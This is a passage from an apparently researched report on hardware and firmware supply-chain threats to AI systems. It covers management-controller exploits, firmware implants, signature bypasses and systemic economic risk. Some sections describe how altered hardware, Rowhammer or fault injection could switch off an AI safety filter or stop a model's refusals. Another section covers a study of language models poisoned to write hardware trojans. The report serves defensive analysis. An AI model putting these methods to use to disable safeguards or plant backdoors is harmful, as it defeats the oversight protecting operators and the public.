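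The exclusion matters more when more dishonest operators could forge a report. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator has removed the safety filter. If only one in 100 such operators could forge a report, a valid report lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If all of them could, the chance stays at 10%.

The exclusion leaves a real gap, but customers of a large cloud company can often accept it. Confidential computing still makes attacks harder for other customers and for intruders who have taken over the host's software, and the company has guards, access records and a reputation to lose. A rogue technician could get around these protections, and KU Leuven's researchers warn that maintenance staff or a government could use an interposer without leaving a trace. The customer should ask for proof of who owns the machine, though this means trusting the company again. An attestation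 report from an unknown host deserves much less weight, because that host may be tampering with the server's hardware.

A laboratory that owns its data centre has the best reason to accept the makers' position, because it controls who enters the building and can provide the physical security that the processors lack. Attestation then gives it a practical way to find machines with the wrong firmware or a missing filter among thousands of servers. Its own staff could still tamper with the servers, and so could others before delivery. The laboratory should therefore examine the memory slots when servers arrive and after maintenance, and keep its own list of processor identities.

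The exclusion is most damaging for an inspector verifying another state's machines, for instance under an agreement that limits what AI systems they may run. The inspected state owns the building, employs the technicians and can easily spend $1,000. It could also sign any certificate of ownership itself. If a company under its control makes the chips, it might not even need an interposer, because the maker may know the secrets behind the attestation keys. A valid report is therefore very weak evidence on its own. It becomes more useful if inspectors have examined the machine, sealed it and watched it since, or if they can recompute samples of its work on hardware they brought. Even then, attestation covers only the machines that the state has declared, not those in a hidden data centre.

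## How adversaries reach the hardware

To corrupt an accelerator, an attacker needs access to it at some point between its design and its disposal. Firmware is the easiest part to reach because it can often be changed remotely, on many machines, after they are installed. Attackers have done this to ordinary servers. No one is publicly known to have used compromised hardware to defeat the safety check of a deployed AI system.

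### From design files to disposal

A company that designs accelerators buys some circuit blocks from other firms and uses specialised software to turn the design into a layout. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, etches the layout into silicon. Other factories package the chip with its memory and solder the package onto a board. The finished server goes to a data centre, gets firmware updates for several years, and ends up with a recycler or a second owner.

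The costs in the table are estimates of scale, since nobody publishes prices for most of these attacks.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Rough cost | How it could be noticed | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit blocks and design tools | Suppliers, tool makers, the designer's engineers | The design, and so every chip | Little for an insider, perhaps millions for an outsider | Design review, proofs of stated properties | Independent review of bought-in blocks |
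| Foundry | Process engineers, mask makers | Circuits on some or all chips | Little for a skilled insider, a state's budget for others | Imaging against a trusted layout | Vetted factories, sample chips taken apart |
| Packaging and board assembly | Factory workers, parts suppliers | Extra or substituted parts, the first firmware | Thousands of dollars and up | X-rays, comparison with a reference board | Approved suppliers, inspection on arrival |
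| Shipping | Carriers, customs, intelligence services | Firmware or parts in chosen machines | Thousands per machine, plus a way into the freight system | Broken seals, delays, wrong firmware hashes | Tamper-evident packing, fresh firmware on arrival |
| Firmware updates | The maker's staff, anyone with a signing key or a usable flaw | Firmware on every machine that accepts the update | Almost nothing with a known flaw, far more for a new one | Hashes measured by a separate chip | Signed updates, prompt patching |
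| Data-centre staff | Technicians, contractors | Cables, memory modules, management settings | Under $1,000 for a memory interposer, plus a willing technician | Cameras, access logs, seals | Locked racks, two people for every repair |
| Co-tenants | Other customers | Data in shared memory, sometimes firmware | The rental price | Memory-error counts, unexpected resets | Separate machines, clean firmware for each customer |
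| Edge devices | The owner | Almost anything | The device and some laboratory equipment | Hardly at all from a distance | Keeping important decisions off the device |
| Disposal | Recyclers, buyers of used parts | Leftover keys, parts that return to the market | The price of a used server | Serial numbers that reappear | Destroying or revoking keys |

An insider can make a difficult stage of an attack easier. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a malicious circuit that slowly stores electrical charge and switches on when fully charged. A single employee of a chip factory could plant it, but an outsider would first have to get into the factory's systems or recruit someone there.

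An attacker who can reach the same goal through several stages will normally use the cheapest. Suppose an attack would cost $20 million at the foundry, $50,000 through a bribed technician or $5,000 through a known firmware flaw. Doubling the cost of the foundry attack would leave the attacker's minimum cost at $5,000, while patching the firmware would raise it to $50,000. The stages aren't fully interchangeable, though, because a bribed technician can't alter every chip of a design.

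Changes made during chip design or at the foundry reach many chips but are hard to target at a particular model. A technician or another customer on the same server can target a known model but usually reaches only a few machines. A malicious firmware update can target a known model across a whole fleet, because an attacker can write it after studying the model.

### The second computer inside a server

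Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main circuit board that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts (Moore 2026, *Lights Out*). It runs on standby power, so it starts before the main processor and keeps running after the server shuts down, until the mains power is cut.

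The controller lets a remote administrator restart a crashed machine, watch its screen, type on its keyboard, install a new operating system and update its firmware. An intruder who logs in as an administrator can do the same. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) warned that operators often overlook strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits in American Megatrends' (AMI) widely used firmware for these controllers (BMCs). NVIDIA's security researchers worked from a copy of the firmware, without its source code. After taking over the BMC, they changed the server's start-up settings and got a command line on its main operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which is meant to let only signed software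 start, was off on that server, but the team confirmed that the BMC could write to the chip holding the start-up settings and switch Secure Boot off. AMI has patched the flaws. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI, also relies on a BMC.

An intruder with this access could presumably restart a server with software that lacks the safety filter, or change the filter's threshold. NVIDIA's team didn't try this. Measured boot should record the different software, so a remote verifier could notice, but only if the intruder can't reach the component that does the measuring.

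### Why reinstalling the system doesn't remove an implant

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malware from the controller's firmware, because the installer writes to the server's disks and the firmware is stored on a separate memory chip. Replacing the disks doesn't remove it either.

Updating the controller's firmware may not remove an implant, because the firmware already running on the controller usually receives the update and then reports which version is installed. Malicious firmware can discard the update and still display the new version number. iLOBleed, an implant found in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers in 2021, did this. According to Moore, it had been in place since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. An operator who suspects such an implant should have the memory chip rewritten directly with external equipment, or replace the board.

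An implant can also remain on a rented server when the next customer takes over. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes *CloudBorne*, a 2019 demonstration in which the company showed this with malicious controller firmware. Giving each customer a separate server doesn't solve the problem, because the two customers use the same machine at different times. A customer with full control of a rented server may also be able to reach its controller through the main operating system, because on many servers the internal channel between the two requires no controller password. Moore reports that companies renting out whole servers disable the channel for this reason.

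### Exposed controllers and a confirmed exploit

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software (CVE-2024-54085) that lets a remote attacker skip the login and get full administrative control. Eclypsium says the attacker could then alter firmware, install ransomware, restart the server endlessly or permanently damage it with excessive voltage. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, but NVIDIA's experiment independently supports the claim that an attacker who controls the controller can control the server.

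CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in June, citing "evidence of active exploitation". NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to fix it or stop using the product. CISA's notice names no attacker or victim, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against AI servers. The flaw was the first in a BMC to enter the catalogue, but attackers had exploited others earlier. Moore's timeline includes ransomware in 2018 and iLOBleed.

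A much older and more widespread weakness is in version 2.0 of IPMI, a management protocol that many controllers use. Before a user has logged in, the controller sends out a hash calculated from the account's password. Anyone who can reach the controller and knows a valid username can collect this hash and test password guesses against it on another computer, so the controller records no failed logins. The protocol requires this exchange, so no patch can remove it.

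The protection therefore depends heavily on the password. Some HPE servers shipped with passwords of eight random digits, which allow $10^8$ (100 million) possibilities. A single GPU can try all of them in seconds. Eight characters from a set of 34 letters and digits allow $34^8$ (about 1.8 trillion) possibilities, roughly 18,000 times as many.

In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 management interfaces using this protocol on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 disclosed password hashes, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Common word lists and predictable factory formats were enough to recover the passwords behind more than 30% of the hashes. Some of the exposed servers belonged to GPU rental companies that had never changed the factory password. Moore's separate scan found 24,129 machines with the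 same weakness, so the count of 24,650 is probably about right.

In Moore's sample of 130,448 management devices inside company networks, 47% disclosed a hash, compared with 19% of those on the public internet. The sample came largely from customers of runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, and may not be representative of an AI laboratory's network. Still, the difference is a good reason not to rely on a firewall alone.

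Customers who each rent a dedicated GPU server may still share the provider's management network, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. An attacker who took over one server's controller might therefore be able to reach another customer's machine. The article also reports that attackers are already trying to exploit exposed controllers.

### When the signature check is the flaw

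Signed firmware is the standard defence against malicious updates. The maker signs a hash of the new firmware with a secret key, and the device installs it only if the signature is valid. This works only if the device verifies the same data it later runs and an attacker can't replace the key used for the check.

In January 2025, Supermicro, a large server maker, released a fix for a flaw that could allow malicious controller firmware to pass validation. Binarly, a firmware security company, then found a way around the fix, as Ivanov (2025) reported in September. In other Supermicro products, Binarly found a similar flaw that could also bypass the controller's root of trust. The fix for this second flaw was incomplete too, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

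These flaws mainly help an attacker who already has a way in, for example by tricking an administrator into installing the altered firmware. But an attacker could also combine them with a weak password or a login flaw to install an implant that survives restarts. CISA assessed one of the flaws within days of its publication and recorded no exploitation as of 20 September 2025 (reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

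Moore found that other makers besides Supermicro had security checks that would look reassuring on a list of features but gave little protection. One unnamed maker's controller calculated a checksum when restoring its settings and then ignored the result. Another maker's controller read the key for verifying signatures from a file that an attacker could replace.

Signatures also protect a processor's microcode. In February 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed that AMD server and desktop processors from the first four Zen generations would accept microcode the researchers had written themselves. To verify a signature, the processor first reduces the update to a hash. AMD had used a hash function that is safe for this purpose only while its key remains secret, but the chips all shared an example key from a published NIST document. Anyone who knew the key could make a different update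 with the same hash, so AMD's signature on the original was also valid for the new one.

The researchers demonstrated the flaw harmlessly by altering the microcode so that the processor's random-number instruction always returned 4. An attacker needs administrator-level control of the machine to do this, and the altered microcode disappears when the power goes off. AMD has released fixes. An attacker could in principle use the flaw to change the outcome of a filter's threshold comparison. The researchers didn't attack a filter, but they showed that Thompson's 1984 remark about hiding a malicious change in microcode was realistic.

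### Confirmed, disputed and laboratory cases

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden from 2013 onwards showed that NSA employees intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to surveillance targets, installed hidden firmware, and sent the equipment on. This is the best evidence that a state will tamper with hardware during shipping. Doing so let the agency choose its targets individually without corrupting a whole production line.

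The evidence for the most famous supply-chain story is much weaker. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards and reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro strongly denied it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. That counts heavily against the story, because people could photograph and test an added chip, and many companies had Supermicro boards and a strong motive to check them.

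In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI accelerator designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator referred to US proposals for tracking exported chips but published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off switches. Both sides had an interest in their claims, since China wanted to encourage domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling its own. Chinese laboratories could take an H20 apart, and China would have had good reason to publish clear evidence of a backdoor. The lack of such evidence makes the accusation less likely to be true but doesn't rule it out, because a small hidden circuit is hard to find.

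| Case | Evidence | Grade | Known purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception of shipped equipment | Leaked internal documents and photographs | Confirmed | Spying |
| iLOBleed implant | Researchers found it in HPE servers | Confirmed | Wiping disks |
| AMI controller flaw | CISA listed it as exploited | Confirmed, with no public details | Unknown |
| Undocumented access in a military-grade FPGA, 2012 | Cambridge researchers extracted it from the chip | Access demonstrated, sabotage disputed | None shown |
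| Hidden chips on Supermicro boards | Bloomberg's reporting | Asserted and denied | Alleged spying |
| Backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 | A regulator's questions | Asserted and denied | Alleged tracking or shutdown |
| Supermicro signature flaws | Researchers bypassed the check | Demonstrated, no known exploitation | Research |
| AMD microcode flaw | Researchers loaded their own microcode | Laboratory only | Research |

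None of the confirmed cases involved an AI safety check. The closest results come from laboratories. For example, Banerjee and colleagues used a Rowhammer attack to help a harmful prompt past a guardrail model, and Horvath and colleagues physically induced faults that stopped small models from refusing. One likely reason for the lack of real cases is that attackers have had easier options. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can try to disguise the request, or download a model with public weights and train the refusals out of it.

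The lack of known cases is more reassuring about criminals than about states. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand payment, so criminal use of a hardware flaw tends to become known. The public learned about the NSA's interceptions from a leak, not from customers finding the implants. If a state had tampered with an AI company's servers to weaken a filter, there might be no public sign of it.

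### How AI changes the cost of access

Chip designers increasingly use language models to write register-transfer-level code, which describes what a circuit does. An attacker can therefore reach the design stage by publishing a useful free model with a hidden flaw and waiting for designers to adopt it, which is easier than infiltrating a chip company.

Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, tested this on four open models. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which contained a hardware trojan. On test prompts designed to trigger the backdoor, 68% to 94% of the circuits the models wrote contained trojans. Another language model judged whether each circuit contained a trojan, and the researchers agreed with more than 90% of the verdicts they checked.

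The poisoned models would have been fairly easy to spot. On a standard test of circuit design, the best of them fell from 57% correct to 29%, and another from 42% to 18%. A chip company testing such a model would probably reject it for poor work. An attacker could limit the drop by using fewer poisoned examples, but the study doesn't show how well the backdoor would then work. The study also covered only the written code. A real design would go through simulation and review before manufacture, though both might miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

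The researchers also proposed a defence, in which a small model trained on trusted designs guides the retraining of the suspect one. In the main tests, this reduced the share of circuits with trojans to between 16% and 32%. This is a large improvement, but the share is still far too high for a chip company to use the output unchecked. A model that has written even one malicious circuit should probably be discarded.

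AI can also help check hardware designs for security flaws. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse the part of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator that receives configuration commands. The models listed what needed protection, proposed a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, this block forwarded 30 of 31 commands without checking whether the sender had permission (the other had an unused address). Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip, because another part may block untrusted senders first. Still, the work shows that AI can do much of the routine labour of testing a design, while simulation provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's assessment.

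The largest effect of language models so far seems to be on firmware. Moore had language models examine 282 versions of management firmware from 40 makers, using about 38 billion tokens in a month. The work produced 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, and 35 draft security advisories. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and Fujitsu among those affected, as well as OpenBMC, an open-source system that many makers build on. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC are also affected.

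Before this work, an attacker could take over 2% of the management devices in Moore's internet scan without needing or guessing a password. The new flaws raised that share to 23%, and within company networks they raised it from 8% to 29%. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* covers another version of the talk and reports a smaller rise on the internet, from about 8% to 21%.

The models had help from Moore, one of the best-known specialists in the field, and his team, who tested the leads and found that most were wrong. When eight models examined the same piece of code, all eight found six of the 12 problems on his list, but two of the problems were each found by only one model. An attacker also needs a valid login to exploit most of the confirmed flaws, and Moore describes getting from the controller to the main server as the hardest step.

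AI seems to help attackers more with firmware than with altering silicon. Anyone can download firmware, search it with a model and test the results in an emulator. A model can also help design a hidden circuit, but the attacker still has to get it into a factory or a supplier's product. Defenders can run the same firmware searches, and manufacturers can run them before release. The danger is greatest for machines already in service, because their owners may take months to install a fix and attackers need only one flaw they can exploit.

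### What laboratories are told to do

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the best-known security advice to AI laboratories. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attackers a laboratory at that level should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers to withstand | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
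| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A controller with a factory password fails at the lowest security levels, since exploiting it takes little money or skill. A memory interposer fits the SL1 budget, but installing one requires entry to the building, so in practice the threat comes from insiders. Corrupting a foundry or a widely used circuit block is mostly a threat at the top two levels. For SL5, RAND recommends measures such as a completely isolated network and frequent, rigorous inspection of devices. The SL5 Task Force, a later initiative, is trying to work out how laboratories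 could reach this level in practice. This work has to start early because data centres and chips take years to plan and build.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of weights, which is a problem of confidentiality. Many of the measures also protect integrity, including locked buildings, vetted staff and signed firmware, but others help much less. For example, limiting how much data can leave a building makes a large model hard to steal, but an attacker may need to send in only a few bytes to disable a filter. A laboratory could therefore reach a high level on RAND's scale and still have weak protection against altered hardware. It would also need integrity measures, such as comparing the weights in memory with the originals and running the filter on separate hardware.

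Laboratories' public commitments stop short of the top level of security. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It said these protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders. In 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, and for stronger physical security in data centres, but these were mostly measures the industry still had to develop. Neither statement explains in detail how the company inspects new servers. Secrecy about that may be sensible, but outsiders then can't judge how good the inspections are.

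Inspection on arrival works best when the buyer has a reference to compare the machine with. The buyer can compare firmware hashes for every server, preferably with a tool that reads the memory chip directly instead of going through the controller. Numbered seals can show that someone opened a crate, if the maker sends the numbers separately and the seals are hard to copy. Examining the chips themselves is much harder. An X-ray method developed in the United States and Switzerland can reconstruct a chip's wiring without destroying it, but in 2019 it could handle only chips up to 12 millimetres on each side, and a large GPU is bigger than that.

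The advice on management controllers is easier to follow. NVIDIA recommends putting them on an isolated network, never exposing them to the internet, patching them quickly and monitoring changes to their firmware and settings. Moore also recommends disabling IPMI wherever possible, setting a different username and password on every device, and blocking connections between controllers so that an intruder can't spread from one to another. A laboratory that rents its servers can't do most of this itself, so it should ask the provider whether customers share a management network and whether the controller's firmware is rewritten before a machine goes to the next customer.

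## What a compromise could do to national security and the economy

An intruder who corrupts one server mainly harms its owner and the owner's customers. A compromise could do far more damage if it reached something that thousands of organisations share. The argument that this could threaten a whole country has four premises:

1. Important functions depend on AI.
2. They depend on a small number of chip designers, foundries and cloud companies.
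3. A capable adversary can reach those companies or their products.
4. The compromise can stay hidden until the adversary uses it.

Therefore one compromise could do national or economy-wide harm.

### How much depends on AI, and on whom

The best figures on AI use come from finance, because regulators ask firms for them. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 UK financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey, though the regulators cautioned that the two surveys differed in respondents and scope.

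Most of this AI advises people. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80% had deployed some, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. A corrupt model at a UK bank would therefore mostly give bad advice, which staff could catch. They may be unlikely to catch it if the advice looks plausible and the model has usually been right.

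Much less is publicly known about military use. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the awards don't show which decisions depend on the companies' models. GPUs also have important uses outside chatbots. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists air-traffic radar, city traffic management and hospital scanners among the systems that contain the company's chips.

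The evidence for concentration is stronger. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The nearest figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73% and 44%. These are shares of supplier relationships, so they don't show how much work runs on each provider. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) reports that the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the wider cloud market rose from about 58% in 2020 to 63% in 2025.

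The hardware is even more concentrated. NVIDIA sells most of the accelerators in data centres, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, as well as AMD's, Google's and Amazon's. A bank that spreads its AI over three clouds could therefore still depend on one foundry. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

Heavy spending is adding to this dependence. The largest builders of AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

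Concentration is the best supported of the four premises. Dependence on AI is growing quickly, but many organisations could probably still work without it for a few days, though more slowly and at greater expense.

### Four harms and the access they need

A compromise could do four rather different kinds of harm.

| Harm | What the attacker needs | When the victim would notice | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|
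| Stolen weights | To read the machines that hold one full copy, and a way to get the data out | Perhaps never | A local break-in, with effects that can spread |
| Degraded results | To cause errors, without choosing which | After weeks or months | Systemic if the cause is a shared design or shared firmware |
| Disabled machines | Control of firmware or power settings on many machines | At once | Systemic if one update reaches the whole fleet |
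| Safeguards off for chosen inputs | Control of the hardware under the filter, knowledge of the software, and a way to send the trigger | Perhaps never | Usually one deployment |

Stealing a model's weights requires the least control, because the attacker changes nothing and needs only one copy. It also makes the developer's safeguards irrelevant, since the thief can run the model without its filters and train out its refusals. A state that wants dangerous answers for its own use would therefore do better to steal a model than to sabotage the filter on someone else's.

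An attacker has more reason to switch off a safeguard if they want to misuse the victim's own system, with its private data, tools or authority to act. Suppose an army uses a model to find tanks in aerial photographs. An enemy who had corrupted the accelerator could paint a pattern on its own tanks that makes the model miss them, much as Warnecke and colleagues' patch made a model misread a stop sign. This could decide a battle, even though it counts as local in the table because it affects only one system.

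Disabling machines is the most plausible route to systemic harm, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the models and one malicious firmware update could work on every server that accepts it. The harm depends heavily on timing. A ten-hour failure of military computing would be a nuisance in an ordinary week but might prevent a response in the first ten hours of a war.

Degrading results would suit an adversary who wants to slow a rival's AI research, because the rival's engineers would probably blame defective chips. But unless the attacker can control where the errors occur, they may not matter.

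### What financial authorities say

Financial authorities worry about shared suppliers because a fault in one can hit many firms on the same day. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It added that AI was linking firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

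The Bank of England also hosts a consortium of companies and AI experts. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members include hardware in the AI supply chain and suggest that firms could suffer related failures even when their AI models differ. Corrupted hardware could cause such failures, because two unrelated models can run on the same chip. The Bank notes that the minutes record members' views and do not indicate its future policy.

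International bodies had reached similar conclusions earlier. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund raised concerns about dependence on a few service providers for AI in capital markets. The next month the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from large economies, listed such dependence among AI's main risks to the financial system, and in October 2025 it advised authorities on how to monitor it.

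The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted faster action and urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which the authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once.

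All this is good evidence that shared suppliers create a systemic risk. It is much weaker evidence about sabotaged chips, because the authorities' concerns cover any failure at a supplier, including accidents.

### What an outage would cost

A large accidental outage gives a rough idea of how much disabled machines could cost. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automation behind an Amazon database service disrupted one of the company's main cloud regions, in Northern Virginia. The monitoring company Parametrix described it as the biggest event it had recorded, in *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant*.

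Parametrix estimated that an AWS outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The outage had a severe phase of about 2.6 hours and a patchier one of 7.5 hours, so the loss was roughly $50 million to $64 million an hour. At the same rate, a three-day outage would cost $3.6 billion to $4.6 billion.

Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider Could Cost US Economy* gives a modelled loss of $15 billion if all of a leading provider's service in the United States, not just one region, went offline for three to six days. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost the United States over $5 billion, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages PCS Latest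 Cyber Kitty Cat Events*.

Insured losses are even harder to estimate. Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025) gives a range of $38 million to $581 million for the Amazon outage. According to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, one reason for the wide range is that many policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, and CyberCube put the disruption at 15 to 16 hours.

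The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day. Even Verisk's $15 billion figure is less than a fifth of one day's output, so an outage of a few days would be expensive but hardly a national economic crisis.

An attack that physically destroyed the machines would be much worse, because replacing them could take months. Verisk's estimate works out to $2.5 billion to $5 billion a day. Over 90 days that would be $225 billion to $450 billion, or about 0.8% to 1.5% of a year's output, but the estimate was meant to cover only a few days. Customers would move to other providers, which would reduce the loss unless those providers had bought the same machines and lost them too. The estimate also covers cloud services in general, most of which run on ordinary processors. Losing only the AI accelerators would cost less today, though the difference will shrink as more work depends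 on them.

### Why wrong answers cost more than missing ones

When a service goes down, everyone notices and most of the loss stops once it returns. An integrity failure can go on for months while the system seems to work, and people act on its results. After discovering it, a firm has to find the affected decisions and undo the wrong ones. A simple formula for the cost is

$$\text{cost} = NT\,(r + ec)$$

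Here $N$ is the number of decisions per day, $T$ is the number of days before discovery, $r$ is the cost of reviewing one decision, $e$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, and $c$ is the cost of correcting a wrong one.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a day and finds out after 90 days that some of its hardware was corrupt. Reviewing all 900,000 decisions at $20 each costs $18 million. If 0.1% of them were wrong and each costs $5,000 to correct, the corrections add $4.5 million. Most of the money goes to the review, because the lender doesn't know which decisions were wrong. A thousand such firms with the same fault would together spend $22.5 billion, more than Verisk's estimate for an outage of several days at a leading cloud provider.

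Good records would greatly reduce the cost of this review. If the lender had logged which machine handled each decision, and the fault was on one machine in a hundred, it would have only 9,000 decisions to review, at a cost of $180,000. The log would have to be kept on a separate machine, or the attacker could alter it.

Finding a compromise early reduces every kind of harm it causes, but firms aren't well prepared to do so. In the UK survey, only about half of firms said they kept monitoring their AI systems after deployment, DIGIT reports. For systems they bought, 24% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 77% for systems they built, according to Lewis Silkin.

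Backups may not help either. A copy from last night already contains the bad results, and the firm can't tell which older copy is safe until it knows when the fault began. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as a strike on a target that a corrupt model misidentified. Discovering the fault may also cause an outage, because the firm has to stop using the corrupt accelerators. Only a minority of the surveyed firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider.

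### Would anyone do it this way?

Attackers can cause the same damage more easily through software. The CrowdStrike failure came from an update with 21 data fields for software built to handle 20, without any attack or hardware fault. An adversary who took over such an update system could presumably do far worse on purpose. This is a strong reason to expect software attacks first and to spend most of a security budget on preventing them. The argument is weaker for a well-defended military network that accepts no outside updates, where altered equipment may be the easier way in. Unlike most malicious software, firmware implants also survive reinstalling the operating system.

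A chip company caught sabotaging its customers would lose most of its business, so it has a strong reason not to do this knowingly. But a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service could sabotage its chips without its knowledge. The engineer wouldn't bear the company's losses, and the intelligence service might even welcome them. The threat of losing business therefore protects customers mainly against sabotage by the company's own management, and less well if a government can give that management orders.

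A hidden capability might work only once, because customers would investigate the first large failure and replace whatever had caused it. A state would therefore probably save the capability for a serious crisis, but the chips may be obsolete by then. If the chance of such a crisis is 5% a year and an accelerator stays in service for five years, there is only a 23% chance that a crisis comes while the accelerator is in use. The state also can't fully test its trojan on the victim's machines without risking exposure, so its generals would have to rely on a weapon that hadn't been fully tested. But replacing a whole generation of accelerators takes months, and disruption lasting that long could be enough for the state's purposes.

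Laboratories also use different models, filters and software, and Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips. A trigger made for one filter would probably fail on another, which is a serious obstacle to switching off many companies' safeguards at once, though not to disabling their machines. But if many customers use the same model provider, a corrupted filter there could affect all of them.

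The weakest premise is that a compromise can stay hidden until the adversary uses it. A trojan is harder to hide when more machines contain it, because more people have a chance to find it. If each independent investigation of a suspect chip had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the trojan, 1,000 investigations would have about a 63% chance of exposing it.

| Independent investigations | Chance that the trojan stays hidden |
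|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Real investigations aren't fully independent. If everyone uses the same tests and the trojan can evade them, the owners learn little more from 5,000 investigations than from one. Still, in the confirmed case of a state tampering with hardware, the NSA intercepted shipments to alter selected machines, not a whole product line.

An accidental flaw can exist in millions of chips for years without becoming public. AMD's first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, but a microcode flaw in four generations of Zen became public only in 2025. An adversary who found such a flaw first would have a hidden capability without planting anything, and if the flaw were discovered, it would look like an honest mistake. But someone else could find and patch it at any time, so the adversary couldn't count on it in a crisis.

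The argument is stronger for attacks that disable machines than for attacks that defeat safety checks. A broad attack on safety checks would need the same hidden change to work against many different filters, and nobody has demonstrated that.

### The dispute over built-in controls

Some lawmakers want chips to contain security features that might themselves become a weakness. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

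The bill isn't law yet. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

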